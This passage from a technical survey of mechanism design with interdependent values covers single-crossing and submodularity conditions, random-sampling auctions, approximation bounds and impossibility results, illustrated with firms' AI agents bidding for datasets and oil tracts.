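Single-crossing is plausible when an agent assesses how useful an item is to its own firm. Dasgupta and Maskin describe a model in which each buyer's value has a common part and a part specific to that buyer, and each buyer gets a noisy estimate of its own value. A high estimate is evidence about both parts of the buyer's own value but only about the common part of a rival's. Suppose there are two buyers and the common part, the specific parts and the noise are independent and normally distributed with equal variance. Each extra unit in one buyer's estimate raises that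 buyer's expected value by 5/8 of a unit and the rival's by 1/8. An AI agent that tests a dataset on its own firm's task is in a similar position.

The condition is less plausible when an agent measures something general that another firm can use better. Eden and colleagues (2019) describe a firm that has better information about demand for a product but is less able to take advantage of it. The table shows the consequences in the oil example, where firm 1 has tested the tract and has the lower fixed cost, while firm 2 has the lower cost per unit.

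| Oil in the tract (s) | Value to firm 1: 2s − 1 | Value to firm 2: 3s − 2 | Who should drill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | −0.2 | −0.8 | nobody |
| 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 | firm 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | either |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | firm 2 |

Firm 1 should drill if the reserve is between 0.5 and 1, and firm 2 should drill if the reserve is larger. Hernando and Michelucci describe the two firms as an incumbent and an entrant, and credit Maskin with showing in 1992 that no auction can implement this allocation when only the incumbent knows how much oil there is. The problem would disappear if the testing firm also had the lower extraction cost. In a variant by Eden and colleagues without fixed costs, the tract is worth 3s to the firm that tested it and 2s to the other, so single-crossing holds.

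The fixed costs matter too. If the tract were worth 2s to the testing firm and 3s to its rival, the inequality would fail everywhere, but the seller would not need the test result because the rival should always drill. The conflict arises when the rival gains more from good news but does worse than the testing firm when the news is bad. For example, a start-up's agent might test a dataset that a large platform also wants. The platform would have to spend a lot to integrate any new data, but it could then spread an improvement over many more users. As in version 2, the start-up should get the dataset if it is mediocre, and the platform should get it if it is excellent.

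### Without any condition on the values

If nothing restricts the values, a deterministic truthful rule may achieve almost none of the best value. In an example from the 2019 paper by Eden and colleagues, only A has a signal, which is 0 or 1. When the signal is 0, the item is worth 1 to A and nothing to B. When it is 1, the item is worth 2 to A and H to B. If A does not win at 0, the rule achieves none of the possible value there. If A does win at 0, it must also win at 1, because its value is higher there. The rule then achieves 2 when H was possible. That is 1/500 of the best value if H is 1,000, and the fraction approaches zero as H grows.

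A coin flip would keep the ratio at 2 or below. With n agents, picking a winner at random achieves at least 1/n of the best value on average. Without a condition on the values, no truthful rule can guarantee more.

In the example that proves it, each of n agents has a signal of 0 or 1. The item is worth 1 to an agent if all the other agents' signals are 1 and nothing otherwise, plus a tiny amount ε if the agent's own signal is 1. When all the signals are 1, the agents' chances of winning add up to at most 1, so some agent wins with a chance of at most 1/n. If only that agent's signal falls to 0, its value for the item falls slightly, so by monotonicity its chance of winning can't rise. But the item is still worth 1 to this agent and only ε to everyone else. The rule therefore achieves little more than 1/n, while giving the item to this agent would achieve 1. Eden and colleagues show that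 knowing how likely the various signals are doesn't help the seller in such cases.

The tiny amount ε fixes a flaw in the original 2018 example, where an agent's value did not depend on its own signal, so payments could have achieved the best allocation with truthful reports, as in the case of Bob and the house. The original example for deterministic rules had the same flaw, and the later version fixes it by letting A's value rise from 1 to 2.

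### When single-crossing nearly holds

In many cases a signal affects a rival's value more than the agent's own, but not by much. Eden and colleagues therefore introduced c-single-crossing in 2018, which allows the effect on others to be up to c times as large:

c · ∂v_i/∂s_i ≥ ∂v_j/∂s_i

Setting c to 1 gives single-crossing itself. In version 2, quality adds 3 to B's value for every 2 it adds to A's, so c is 1.5, as it is in the oil example. In another of their examples, two retail chains want the same shop, and each has estimated how rich the neighbourhood is. The chain that sells luxury goods gains somewhat more from rich customers than the chain that sells ordinary goods, and c is 1.18. No finite c fits the house example, because the condition of the house changes its value to Alice by 99 but doesn't affect its value to Bob.

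For two bidders, a deterministic rule guarantees a ratio of at most c. The seller starts with both signals at their lowest level and gives the item to the bidder with the higher value. That bidder also wins at all its higher signals, as long as the other's signal stays the same. The seller then raises the losing bidder's signal by one step and repeats. If a bidder's value is at least as high as its rival's when it first wins, then c times the winner's value stays at least as high as the rival's value as the winner's signal rises, because c times the winner's value rises at least as fast.

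In version 2 the procedure starts at a quality of 0, where the dataset is worth 2 to A and nothing to B. A wins there and therefore at every higher quality. This is the best allocation up to a quality of 2. Above that, the ratio of B's value to A's is 3s / (2s + 2), which peaks at 9/8 at the maximum quality of 3. Always licensing to A therefore loses at most a ninth of the best value, much less than the third that a ratio of 1.5 would allow. The general guarantee is looser because it doesn't account for how far signals can vary. If quality could go up to 10, the dataset would be worth 22 to A and 30 to B at that quality, a ratio of 1.36, and this ratio approaches 1.5 as the upper limit on quality rises.

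No deterministic truthful rule does better in version 2, because A has to win at a quality of 0 and therefore at every quality. A lottery that gives A the dataset with probability 0.9 does slightly better in the worst case. It achieves 1.8 out of 2 at a quality of 0 and 8.1 out of 9 at a quality of 3, a loss of one tenth in each case. But it loses value whenever the quality is below 2, where always choosing A loses none.

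Loiseau and colleagues show how to calculate the exact best deterministic ratio for any two agents. They look for pairs of signal combinations where giving the item to one agent in the first forces the seller to give it to the same agent in the second. If this agent is the right winner in the first and the wrong one in the second, the seller has to make a mistake in one of them and can choose the smaller mistake. The pair whose smaller mistake is largest determines the best ratio. In version 2, that pair is the qualities 0 and 3, and the ratio is 9/8. Their calculation also covers values that don't satisfy c-single-crossing for the c in question, so the condition is sufficient for a ratio of c but not necessary.

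The guarantee of c is nevertheless the best that a deterministic rule can offer in terms of c alone. Suppose two bidders have signals of 0 or 1, and each values the item at their own signal plus twice the other's, so that c is 2. If only bidder 2's signal is 1, the item is worth 2 to bidder 1 and 1 to bidder 2. If only bidder 1's signal is 1, these values are reversed. A deterministic rule with a ratio below 2 must give the item to bidder 1 in the first case and bidder 2 in the second. Monotonicity would then require both bidders to win when both signals are 1, which is impossible with a single item. Choosing the winner by coin flip avoids this contradiction and achieves an expected value of 1.5 out of 2 in the first two cases, for a ratio of 4/3.

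With more than two bidders, deterministic rules generally cannot achieve a ratio of c, although they can when each bidder has only two possible signals. Eden and colleagues show this, and their procedure for the general case adds bidders one at a time and guarantees a ratio of (n − 1)c. The first bidder starts as the provisional winner, and bidders who have not yet joined count as having their lowest signal. When a new bidder joins, the seller raises its signal step by step from the lowest to the reported one. The newcomer takes over if the provisional winner's value falls too far below the newcomer's or below the highest value so far. Each newcomer adds at most c to the ratio.

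This guarantee is often worse than that of picking a winner at random. With ten agents and a c of 1.5, it is 13.5, compared with 10 for a random winner. The procedure does much better if the seller orders the bidders at random. If the values are also concave, meaning that a signal changes a value less when the other signals are already high, the ratio is at most 2c, or 3 in this case. Without concavity, the guarantee is 2c^(3/2)√n. With ten agents this is still worse than picking at random, but with 100 agents and the same c it is about 37, compared with 100 for a random winner.

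Conditions like these also make the calculations manageable. Loiseau and colleagues show that finding the best deterministic rule for arbitrary values is NP-hard even with four agents, so no known method is fast in every case. The best randomised rule is easier to compute, in time that grows moderately with the size of the full table of values, but the table grows very fast. With ten agents and five possible signals each, it covers 9,765,625 combinations. The generalised Vickrey auction needs only the values at the reported signals and at those checked while searching for the lowest signal with which the winner would still win.

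### Several items and restricted combinations

The generalised Vickrey auction still works when the seller has several identical items. If the items differ, it is no longer enough for single-crossing to hold for each item separately. In the table, which adapts an example from the 2019 paper by Eden and colleagues, A and B each want only one of two datasets, X and Y, and only A has a signal.

| A's signal | X to A | Y to A | X to B | Y to B |
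|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 102 | 100 | 100 | 1 |

A's signal raises the value of X by 101 for A and 100 for B, and the value of Y by 100 for A and nothing for B. Single-crossing therefore holds for both datasets. The best allocation gives A X at a signal of 0, for a total value of 2, and Y at a signal of 1, for a total of 200. But A prefers X to Y by 1 at a signal of 0 and by 2 at a signal of 1. A will report a signal of 0 honestly only if X costs at most 1 more than Y, and a signal of 1 honestly only if X costs at least 2 more, so no prices make A honest at both signals.

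The condition fails here because it compares what the same item is worth to different agents, while A's choice of report depends on what different items are worth to A. If the numbers of about 100 grow without limit, deterministic truthful rules can guarantee no more than half of the best value. In another example, truthful rules that use chance can guarantee no more than (2 + √2)/4 of it, or about 85%. Dasgupta and Maskin's stronger condition does suffice for several goods. It requires that when two allocations tie for the highest total value, an agent's signal raises the total value of the one the agent prefers by more. In the table, the signal instead raises the total more for the allocation that A likes less, from 0 to 200, than for the other one, from 2 to 103.

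Restrictions on who can be served together cause a similar problem. Suppose a seller can either give A an exclusive licence to a dataset or give ordinary licences to five other firms. If A's test goes badly, the data are worth 1 to A and nothing to the others. If it goes well, they are worth 101 to A and 100 to each of the others. Single-crossing holds, since a good result adds 100 to every firm's value. But A should win after a bad test and lose after a good one, because the data are then worth 500 in total to the other five. A deterministic truthful rule has to license A in both cases, so after a good test it achieves only 101 out of a possible 500. Eden and colleagues show that with n firms, the ratio of the best possible value to the value achieved can come arbitrarily close to n − 1. A coin flip between A and the five others keeps the ratio to at most 2.

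Single-crossing also helps when the party with the information already owns the item, though it guarantees less. *Interdependent Bilateral Trade* (2025) considers a fully informed seller and a partly informed buyer, whose degree of information β is between 0 and 1. Under single-crossing, some mechanism keeps the ratio below a constant, however little the buyer knows. Without single-crossing, no mechanism can guarantee a ratio below 2/(3β), which is about 6.7 when β is 0.1.

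## Submodularity over signals: honest mechanisms that come close to the best

Single-crossing fails when a rival gains more from good news than the agent that holds it, as B does in version 2 of the dataset case. The seller may then have to give up the best allocation to get honest reports, but it can often still guarantee a fixed share of the best value. The condition for this guarantee restricts how the signals combine, but not how strongly one agent's signal affects another's value.

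### Assessments that overlap

A value function is submodular over signals (SOS) if a signal changes the value less when the other signals are already high. Write s_−j for the signals of everyone except agent j, and s′_−j for a second set of signals in which nobody's is lower. SOS requires that for all agents i and j, every signal s_j and every increase δ,

v_i(s_j + δ, s_−j) − v_i(s_j, s_−j) ≥ v_i(s_j + δ, s′_−j) − v_i(s_j, s′_−j)

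Assessments that partly repeat one another satisfy this condition. Suppose two agents have tested overlapping samples of a dataset, which is worth √(s_1 + s_2) to a buyer. Raising s_1 from 0 to 9 adds 3 to the value if s_2 is 0, but only 1 if s_2 is 16. Assessments that are valuable only together violate the condition. If one agent has checked a set of recordings, another has checked the transcripts, and the buyer needs both to be good, the value might be s_1 · s_2. Raising s_1 from 0 to 9 then adds nothing if s_2 is 0, but 144 if s_2 is 16.

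The previous section's proof that no truthful rule can beat picking a winner at random used values of this second kind, because each agent wanted the item only if all the others had good news. Eden and colleagues proposed SOS in 2019 to exclude such cases. It allows any value that adds up the effects of the separate signals, such as the painting's value in the resale example.

Single-crossing compares how one signal affects different agents, while SOS compares how one signal affects the same agent at different levels of the other signals. Neither condition implies the other. Version 2 satisfies SOS because A's signal is the only one, but it violates single-crossing. If an item is worth s_1 · s_2 to both of two agents, single-crossing holds because each signal moves both values equally, but SOS fails because each signal has a larger effect when the other is higher.

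Any guarantee under SOS alone requires a randomized rule. In the previous section's example without any condition, only A has a signal, so the values satisfy SOS. Yet monotonicity forces a deterministic rule to choose A even when the item is worth far more to B.

### The Random Sampling Vickrey auction

The auction that Eden and colleagues designed for SOS values works as follows:

1. Each agent reports its signal.
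2. The seller tosses a fair coin for each agent. Heads makes the agent a certain loser, who gets nothing and pays nothing whatever the reports say. Tails makes it a potential winner.
3. The seller estimates what the item is worth to each potential winner from that agent's own report and the certain losers' reports. It sets the signals of the other potential winners to their lowest level.
4. The potential winner with the highest estimate gets the item. It pays what the item would be worth to it, given everyone else's reports, at the lowest signal with which it would still have won.

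Suppose three bidders each value the painting at their own signal plus half the sum of the others'. Their signals are 10, 6 and 4, so their values are 15, 13 and 12. The coin flips rule out bidder 3. The estimates are 10 + 2 = 12 for bidder 1 and 6 + 2 = 8 for bidder 2, so bidder 1 wins. Bidder 1 would have won with any signal above 6, and at a signal of 6 the painting would be worth 6 + 5 = 11 to them, so they pay 11.

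The price includes bidder 2's signal even though the estimate did not use it. If the seller charged the estimate of 8 instead, bidder 1 would have a reason to exaggerate a signal of 5, because they could then win a painting worth 10 to them for 8.

In version 2, A lied because an honest report of good quality raised B's computed value. Here a potential winner's report has no effect on any rival's estimate. A higher signal raises only that agent's own estimate, so it can never turn a win into a loss, and the rule is monotone. Certain losers' reports do affect the estimates, but these agents gain nothing by misreporting. This reasoning applies to every split, so honesty remains a best choice even for an agent that knows how the coins fell.

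An agent that knows it will lose has no reason to be honest either. If its firm would rather see one competitor get the dataset than another, the agent can tilt the estimates without losing anything. The seller can reduce this risk by tossing the coins only after the reports are in, so that every agent has to allow for the chance that it will win.

### The proof that half the value survives

Ignoring so many signals makes the estimates too low, but under SOS they average at least half the true value. To prove this, take a potential winner i whose true value for the item is V, and divide the other agents into two groups, S and T. Let a be the estimate for i when S are the certain losers and T are potential winners, and let b be the estimate when the groups swap roles. Let c be i's value for the item if all signals in both groups were at their lowest level.

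Raising T's signals from their lowest level to their true level adds b − c to the value if S's signals are at their lowest level. It adds V − a if S's signals are at their true level. SOS says that the first increase is at least as large as the second. (The definition covers one signal at a time, but the seller can raise T's signals one after another and add up the steps.) This gives

b − c ≥ V − a

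Since c is never negative, a + b is at least V, so the average of the two estimates is at least V/2. Every split has exactly one mirror image, and fair coins make the two equally likely, so the average over all splits is also at least V/2.

For example, suppose the item's value to agent i is the square root of the sum of all signals. Agent i's own signal is 0, and two other agents have signals of 9 and 16, so the true value is 5. The estimate is 5 if both of the others are certain losers and 0 if neither is. If only one is, the estimate is 3 when that agent's signal is 9 and 4 when it is 16. The estimates for a split and its mirror image add up to 5 for one pair and 7 for the other, and the average over the four splits is 3.

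The lemma implies that the auction has an approximation ratio of at most 4. The agent with the highest value is a potential winner half the time, and its estimate then averages at least half its true value, so the highest estimate averages at least a quarter of the highest value. The winner's true value is at least its estimate, because the ignored signals can only raise the value.

The guarantee weakens gradually if the values violate SOS. Under d-SOS, a signal's effect may be up to d times as large when the other signals are higher. The same pairing argument shows that the estimates average at least 1/(d + 1) of the true value, which gives a ratio of 2(d + 1).

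### How the auction does in version 2

The table shows the four equally likely splits in version 2 when the quality is 3. At that quality, the dataset is worth 8 to A and 9 to B.

| A's role | B's role | Estimate for A | Estimate for B | Winner | Value achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Potential winner | Potential winner | 8 | 0 | A | 8 |
| Potential winner | Certain loser | – | – | A | 8 |
| Certain loser | Potential winner | – | 9 | B | 9 |
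| Certain loser | Certain loser | – | – | nobody | 0 |

The auction averages 25/4 = 6.25 out of a possible 9, a ratio of 1.44, which is much better than the worst-case ratio of 4. But a fair coin flip between A and B achieves 8.5, and always licensing to A achieves 8.

Choosing the winner at random from n agents guarantees a ratio of n, so the auction's guarantee is better only with five or more agents. If only one of 100 agents has any real use for the data, choosing at random achieves about 1% of the best value, while the auction achieves at least 25%.

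The flaw in the last row of the table is easy to fix. If everyone is a certain loser, the seller can give the item for free to an agent picked at random. That choice doesn't depend on any report, so it gives nobody a reason to lie, and it raises the average in version 2 from 6.25 to 8.375. The flaw also matters less with more agents, since the chance that ten coins all come up heads is 1 in 1,024.

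The discarded information is a more serious problem. In the first row, the estimate for B is 0 although the data are worth 9 to it, because the only test result belongs to another potential winner. Adding agents helps if many of them hold similar information, because the certain losers' reports then cover most of it, but not if a single agent holds all the relevant information. The seller also has to replace each ignored signal with the worst possible one, which is a stronger assumption than having no test, so the estimates will be very pessimistic if a terrible test result would make a dataset worthless.

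### Tighter bounds for a single item

No truthful rule can guarantee a ratio below 2 under SOS, even if it only has to be truthful on average over its own random draw. Eden and colleagues prove this with two agents, A and B, where only A has a signal. When the signal rises, the item's value to A rises from 1 to just above 1, and its value to B rises from 0 to a very large number H. A ratio below 2 requires A to win more than half the time at the low signal, where B's value is 0. By monotonicity, A then also wins more than half the time at the high signal, so the rule achieves little more than H/2 out of a possible H. A coin flip achieves a ratio of exactly 2 with two agents, so 2 is the best possible guarantee in that case.

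Lu, Sun and Zhou (2022), in *Better Approximation for Interdependent SOS Valuations*, lowered the general ratio from 4 to 3.315. They observed that random sampling does worst when one agent's value is far above all the others', because the item is then almost wasted whenever that agent is a certain loser. They therefore combined it with a rule that does well in just this case. The new rule gives agent i the item with probability

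½ · (1 − best value without agent i and its signal / best value with everyone)

At a quality of 3 in version 2, removing A and its test result leaves a best value of 0, so A wins with probability 1/2. Removing B leaves 8 out of 9, so B wins with probability 1/18. Nobody wins in the remaining 4/9 of cases. The probabilities never add up to more than 1, because SOS limits the total loss from removing signals one at a time. Raising an agent's signal increases only the second of the two values in the formula, so the rule is monotone.

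The new rule secures at least (1 − r)/2 of the best value, where r is the second-highest value divided by the highest. Random sampling in which each agent is barred from winning with probability p secures at least p(1 − p)(1 + p · r). As r rises, the first guarantee falls and the second increases. Lu and colleagues run the new rule about 21% of the time and random sampling with p of about 0.54 otherwise, so the effects of r cancel out and the combination guarantees 30.2% of the best value, or 1/3.315.

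If each agent's signal can take only two values, such as "oil" and "no oil", the gap closes. Amer and Talgam-Cohen (2021), in *Auctions with Interdependence and SOS*, construct a rule with a ratio of 2 in which every agent's chance of winning is either 0 or 1/2. For each combination of signals, their algorithm looks for two agents whose values add up to at least the highest value, and picks one of them with equal probability. If no such pair exists, the agent with the highest value wins half the time. An agent that wins half the time with a low signal must also do so with a high one, and most of the proof shows that meeting this requirement never worsens the ratio. The algorithm goes through every combination of signals, so it is practical only for small numbers of agents.

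### Several winners and several items

In the previous section, single-crossing did not help a seller who could give either an exclusive licence to A or ordinary licences to five other firms. Random sampling works unchanged in such cases. The seller picks the permitted group of potential winners with the highest total estimate, and the ratio is still 4 as long as every subset of a permitted group is also permitted.

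If A's test goes well in that example, the data are worth 101 to A and 500 in total to the other five firms. When A is a certain loser, the seller knows the result and licenses an average of 2.5 of the others, for a value of 250. When A is a potential winner, the estimates for the others are 0, so A wins and the value is 101. The average over the two cases is 175.5, compared with 101 for a deterministic truthful rule and 300.5 for a coin flip between A and the other five. The coin flip does well because there are only two groups to choose between.

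When the items differ, Eden and colleagues need a stronger condition called separable SOS. Each agent's value must be the sum of a part that depends only on the agent's own signal and a part that depends only on the others' signals and satisfies SOS. The seller then runs a VCG auction among the potential winners, using the estimates as values, and also charges each winner for the value missing from its estimate. Because values are separable, this missing value depends only on the other agents' signals, so no agent can lower the charge by lying.

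The ratio is again 4, even if each agent has a separate signal for every combination of items. Philippe Jehiel and Benny Moldovanu showed in 2001 that the best allocation generally cannot be achieved when information has several dimensions, but under separable SOS an honest mechanism can still achieve at least a quarter of its value.

Without separability, the known guarantees depend on how many levels each signal can take. If each agent has a single signal with k possible levels, the ratio is k + 3, or 8 for a five-point rating. It improves to 2 log₂ k + 4 under strong SOS, which also requires a signal's effect to diminish as that signal rises. For a 100-point rating, this is about 17 instead of 103. Lu and colleagues point out that strong SOS, unlike SOS, depends on the numbers used to label the signals and not only on their order. Renaming three grades from 1, 2 and 3 to 1, 10 and 100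 may therefore change whether values satisfy strong SOS, but not whether they satisfy SOS.

| Setting | Ratio that a truthful rule guarantees | Proven lower limit | Source of the guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| One item, random sampling | 4 | 2 | Eden and colleagues |
| One item, combined rule | 3.315 | 2 | Lu and colleagues |
| One item, two possible signals per agent | 2 | 2 | Amer and Talgam-Cohen |
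| One item, two bidders | 2 | 2 | coin flip |
| One item, d-SOS | 2(d + 1) | grows like √d | Eden and colleagues |
| Several winners, restricted groups | 4 | 2 | Eden and colleagues |
| Different items, separable SOS | 4 | 2 | Eden and colleagues |
| Different items, one signal with k levels | k + 3 | 2 | Eden and colleagues |

In March 2026, Loiseau and colleagues still gave 3.315 as the best known ratio for a single item.

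### When the value functions are private too

All the rules above require the seller to know every agent's value function. In *Private Interdependent Valuations*, Eden, Goldner and Zheng (2021) question why a seller who doesn't know what a buyer has learned would know exactly how that buyer turns everyone's information into a value. For example, an oil company's production costs are as private as its seismic tests.

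When value functions are private, an agent can misreport its signal and offset the effect on its own value by misreporting its value function too. In version 1, A could report a quality of 0, which lowers B's computed value to 2, while claiming that even poor data are worth 9 to A. Single-crossing doesn't prevent this. Suppose an item is worth s_1 · s_2 to each of two agents and both signals are 1. A deterministic rule can't give the item to both, so suppose agent 2 doesn't get it. Agent 2 could claim that its signal is 0 and that its value is 0.5 plus its signal. If that were true, the item would be worth 0 to agent 1 and 0.5 to agent 2, so a rule with any guarantee would have to give it to agent 2 for at most 0.5, even though it is actually worth 1 to agent 2. Randomized rules do little better, because under single-crossing alone they can guarantee no more than choosing a winner at random.

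To remove the motive for such lies, a mechanism must let an agent's own report affect its chance of winning only through the value the report implies, not through the signal or function behind that value. Under SOS, Eden, Goldner and Zheng found a rule that does this, with a ratio that grows no faster than the square of the logarithm of the number of agents. With n agents, each one reports what the item would be worth under 2n − 1 combinations of signals, rather than a complete value function. Ten agents would answer 19 questions each.

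*Constant Approximation for Private Interdependent Valuations*, by Eden, Feldman and colleagues, then removed the dependence on the number of agents. Its rule compares each agent's value with what the item would be worth to its rivals if that agent's own signal were as unfavourable to them as possible. An agent whose value is still higher than its rivals' is a candidate. If the item's value to each agent is set by the single most favourable assessment, only one signal can lower the highest value, so there are at most two candidates. Giving each a half chance of winning the item then yields a ratio of 2.

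With SOS values, removing any one of many signals may lower the highest value a little, which can produce many candidates. But these losses add up to no more than the value itself, so few of them can be large. The rule rounds all values down to a randomly placed scale on which each step is double the last, so that small losses rarely change a rounded value, and it breaks ties at random. The expected number of candidates is then at most 4. Each agent's chance of winning is a quarter of its chance of being a candidate, and rounding worsens the ratio by a further factor of about 1.39, to 5.55. A version with a ratio of 8.32 also covers values that fall when some signals rise.

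Eden, Feldman and colleagues (2024), in *Private Interdependent Valuations*, reduced the ratio for a single item to 5. The best known ratio therefore rises only from 3.315 to 5 when the seller doesn't know the value functions, compared with a rise from 1 to n under single-crossing.

### Decisions that affect everyone

Random sampling works only if the seller can leave some agents with nothing. A group that chooses one library site, job candidate or dataset for everyone can't do this. Cohen, Feldman and colleagues show in *Interdependent Public Projects* that in a choice among m projects, no lottery over truthful deterministic rules can guarantee more than the 1/m of the best total value that a random choice achieves, even if the values are SOS, separable and linear.

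With two agents, their proof works as follows. Firms A and B will jointly license one of three datasets, X, Y or Z, and each firm has either good news or none. The table gives the total value to the two firms, leaving out tiny amounts.

| Who has good news | X | Y | Z | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 2 | 0 | 0 | X |
| Only B | 2 | 1,000 | 0 | Y |
| Both | 2 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | Z |

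A gets the entire value of 1,000 from Y, and B gets the entire value of 1,000,000 from Z, but each of these values depends on the other firm's news. Each firm's own news adds only tiny amounts to its own values, with the most for X, less for Y and the least for Z.

If A has no good news, B's good news should move the choice from X to Y. But this news makes B prefer X over Y slightly more strongly, so no payments can make B honest under that rule, for the same reason as in version 2. If B has good news, A's good news should move the choice from Y to Z. But this news makes A prefer Y over Z slightly more strongly, so no payments can make A honest either. A truthful deterministic rule can therefore be right in only one of the three cases, and it achieves almost nothing in the other two. Any lottery over such rules has at least one case in which it is right at most a third of the time.

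A ratio of 4 is again achievable if the group can exclude some members from using whatever it chooses, as a swimming club or the host of a shared dataset can. The certain losers then help determine the choice through their reports but get no access. Excluding them is more wasteful than in an auction, where only one buyer can have the item, because they could have used the dataset at no extra cost.

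### Contracts that go to the lowest bidder

A rule that reaches the best value a quarter of the time achieves at least a quarter of that value on average, whatever happens otherwise. There is no such guarantee for costs, as the coin flip between two contractors in the first section showed. Loiseau and colleagues prove that a rule's ratio for costs is never below its ratio for the corresponding values, and that the two are equal for deterministic rules. The buyer of a service also usually can't leave the job undone, which rules out auctions where sometimes nobody wins.

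The damage can be unavoidable. Suppose contractor A knows whether a job is hard or easy, and the costs are as follows.

| | Cost to A | Cost to B |
|---|---|---|
| Hard job | 200 | 20,000 |
| Easy job | 100 | 1 |

A should do the hard job and B the easy one. But A's cost is lower when the job is easy, so monotonicity requires A to get the easy job at least as often as the hard one. Choosing between them by coin flip costs 10,100 on average for the hard job and 50.50 for the easy one, which is 50.5 times the minimum in both cases. If A gets the hard job less than half the time, the ratio for the hard job goes up. If A gets it more than half the time, A must also get the easy job more than half the time, and the ratio for the easy job goes up. So no truthful rule can do better than 50.5, and more extreme costs for B would make the ratio arbitrarily large. A condition like SOS would not help,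 because only one agent has a signal.

### Computing the best rule

The mechanisms for SOS values use the same method in every case. A seller could instead compute the truthful rule with the lowest ratio for the particular value functions, without assuming SOS. In version 2, this would give a ratio just above 1.1 instead of a general guarantee of 4. Loiseau and colleagues show when such a search is feasible. With two agents, an algorithm finds the best rule, randomized or deterministic, in little more time than it takes to read the full table of values. If each signal has only two possible values, another algorithm finds the best deterministic rule almost as fast.

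Finding the best deterministic rule is NP-hard with four agents. Finding a truthful rule within any fixed ratio of the best is also NP-hard, even if some truthful rule achieves the best allocation everywhere.

A seller needs the outcome only for the signals the agents report, but computing only that outcome doesn't save much work either. Suppose two agents value the item equally at every combination of signals except one, where it is nearly worthless to one of them. Always giving the item to the other agent would be optimal. To know which agent that is, the seller has to find the exceptional combination, which could be almost anywhere in the table. Monotonicity links the choice at that combination to the choice at the reported signals, so a wrong choice at the exceptional combination can force a wrong choice at the reported signals. Loiseau and colleagues prove that with n agents and k possible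 signals each, any method must in the worst case look up a number of values proportional to kⁿ.

Random sampling avoids this by relying on SOS rather than the details of the table. To choose a winner, it needs one estimate for each potential winner, so at most ten with ten agents. It needs a few more to find the winner's price.

### Agents that arrive one at a time

A seller may have to deal with each agent as it arrives, before hearing from the rest. *Online Combinatorial Allocation with Interdependent Values* (Feldman, Mauras and colleagues, 2025) studies the case where agents arrive in random order and the seller must immediately and irrevocably decide what each one gets. With fixed private values and a single item, this is the classic secretary problem, where the best possible ratio is e, about 2.72.

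When values are interdependent, a later arrival's signal can change what an item was worth to an agent that the seller has already served or turned away. The seller therefore can't calculate ordinary VCG payments at the time of the decision. But random arrival helps, because the agents that have come so far are always a random sample of the whole group, much like the certain losers in random sampling. In place of SOS, Feldman and colleagues assume that if the signals are split into two groups, the value with one group's signals alone plus the value with the other's alone is at least the value with all of them.

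If all agents are honest, the ratio is then 2e, or about 5.44, even when agents want bundles of different items. If agents may lie and each wants only one of several items, a truthful mechanism achieves 4e, or about 10.9, as long as the values are also separable. An earlier mechanism achieves the same ratio for a single item, but this is better than the guarantee from picking a winner at random only when there are 11 or more agents. For bundles, no truthful mechanism with a constant ratio is known, even when values are private. All these ratios are averages over the order of arrival, so they fail if firms can choose when to send their agents.

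## Payments settled after the outcome is observed

The mechanisms so far set the payments when the decision is made, using only the reports. In examples like version 2 of the dataset case, the seller had to accept a worse allocation to get honest reports. A seller who can wait to set the payments may avoid this loss. Once a firm has used the dataset or pumped the oil, somebody knows more about its value, and the payments can depend on that knowledge too.

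Delaying payment until the outcome is observed helps most when an agent has private information about both the facts and what its firm wants. In this harder case, single-crossing is no longer enough to make mechanisms that rely only on reports work.

### Several findings and one payment

Suppose firms A and B will jointly license one of two datasets, X or Y, and A's agent has tested both. X is worth its quality, x, to each firm. Y is worth its quality, y, to A, but is always worth 1 to B.

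| Test results | X to A | Y to A | Total for X | Total for Y | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x = 4, y = 6 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 7 | X |
| x = 1, y = 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | Y |

Each test result moves A's value at least as much as B's, so single-crossing holds for both datasets. But A's payment can depend only on which dataset its report leads to, because if two reports led to the same dataset at different prices, A would always submit the cheaper one. So the payments can only set a fixed discount on X relative to Y. In the first row, A prefers Y by 2, so it will accept X only if the discount is at least 2. In the second row, A prefers Y by 1, so it will accept Y only if the discount is at most 1.

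Jehiel and Moldovanu (2001), in *Efficient Design with Interdependent Valuations*, showed that this failure is the normal case when signals have several dimensions. In their model, each agent has a separate finding about each option, and each finding adds to the agents' values in fixed proportions. An honest mechanism can always reach the best choice only if, for each agent and each pair of options X and Y,

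(effect of x on own value) / (effect of y on own value) = (effect of x on total value) / (effect of y on total value)

In the example, the left side is 1 and the right side is 2. Jehiel and Moldovanu call this requirement a congruence condition. It holds if values are private, meaning each agent's findings affect only its own value, or if each finding affects all agents equally. It would hold with probability zero if the effects were picked at random. The result applies even to Bayes-Nash truthfulness, the weakest of the three kinds, but it assumes that different agents' signals are statistically independent. It also concerns only the exact optimum. A mechanism that ignores the interdependence may lose very little if the agents' findings hardly affect one another's values.

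When each agent's signal is a single number, the equation is replaced by a weaker requirement about order. The options whose value to the agent rises fastest with its signal must also be the options whose total value rises fastest with that signal. Many value functions meet this requirement, which is why the single-crossing condition could work in earlier sections.

Another of their results applies to the house that Bob wants to rebuild. A price of exactly 10 made Bob honest about the house's condition because the seller knew that it was worth 10 to him. If only Bob knows what the house is worth to him, no payments can reliably make him reveal its condition, because for any given value he faces the same prices and has the same preferences over them whatever he knows about the condition. Jehiel and Moldovanu attribute such failures to a shortage of instruments, since one payment per option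 can't extract several pieces of information about that option.

Jehiel and several co-authors strengthened the result in 2006 for ex post truthfulness. *Dynamic Mechanism Design with Interdependent Valuations* (Nath, Zoeter and colleagues, 2015) summarises the stronger result as showing that, for almost all value functions with multidimensional signals, payments can make a deterministic rule truthful only if the rule chooses the same outcome whatever the agents report. The separable values in the previous section are among the exceptions.

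### Wishes disguised as facts

The same problem can arise when an agent has only one finding about the world but also has private preferences. In *Data-Driven Mechanism Design*, Bergemann, Bojko and colleagues (2024) study agents that each have a preference type θ_i, which describes what the agent wants, and a signal s_i about a state ω that matters to everyone. They prove that mechanisms based on reports alone can fail even if each signal is a single number and payoffs are supermodular, meaning that a higher signal makes every agent want a higher decision. Earlier work had found honest and efficient mechanisms under conditions like these. One known exception to the problem is when each agent has zero informational size, meaning that its signal adds nothing to what the others' signals already reveal.

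Their quadratic-loss example shows where the conflict lies. Suppose firms A and B share rented computing capacity and have to choose an amount x before they know the demand ω. Each firm wants the capacity to exceed demand by its own margin θ_i and loses the square of any deviation:

u_i = −(x − ω − θ_i)²

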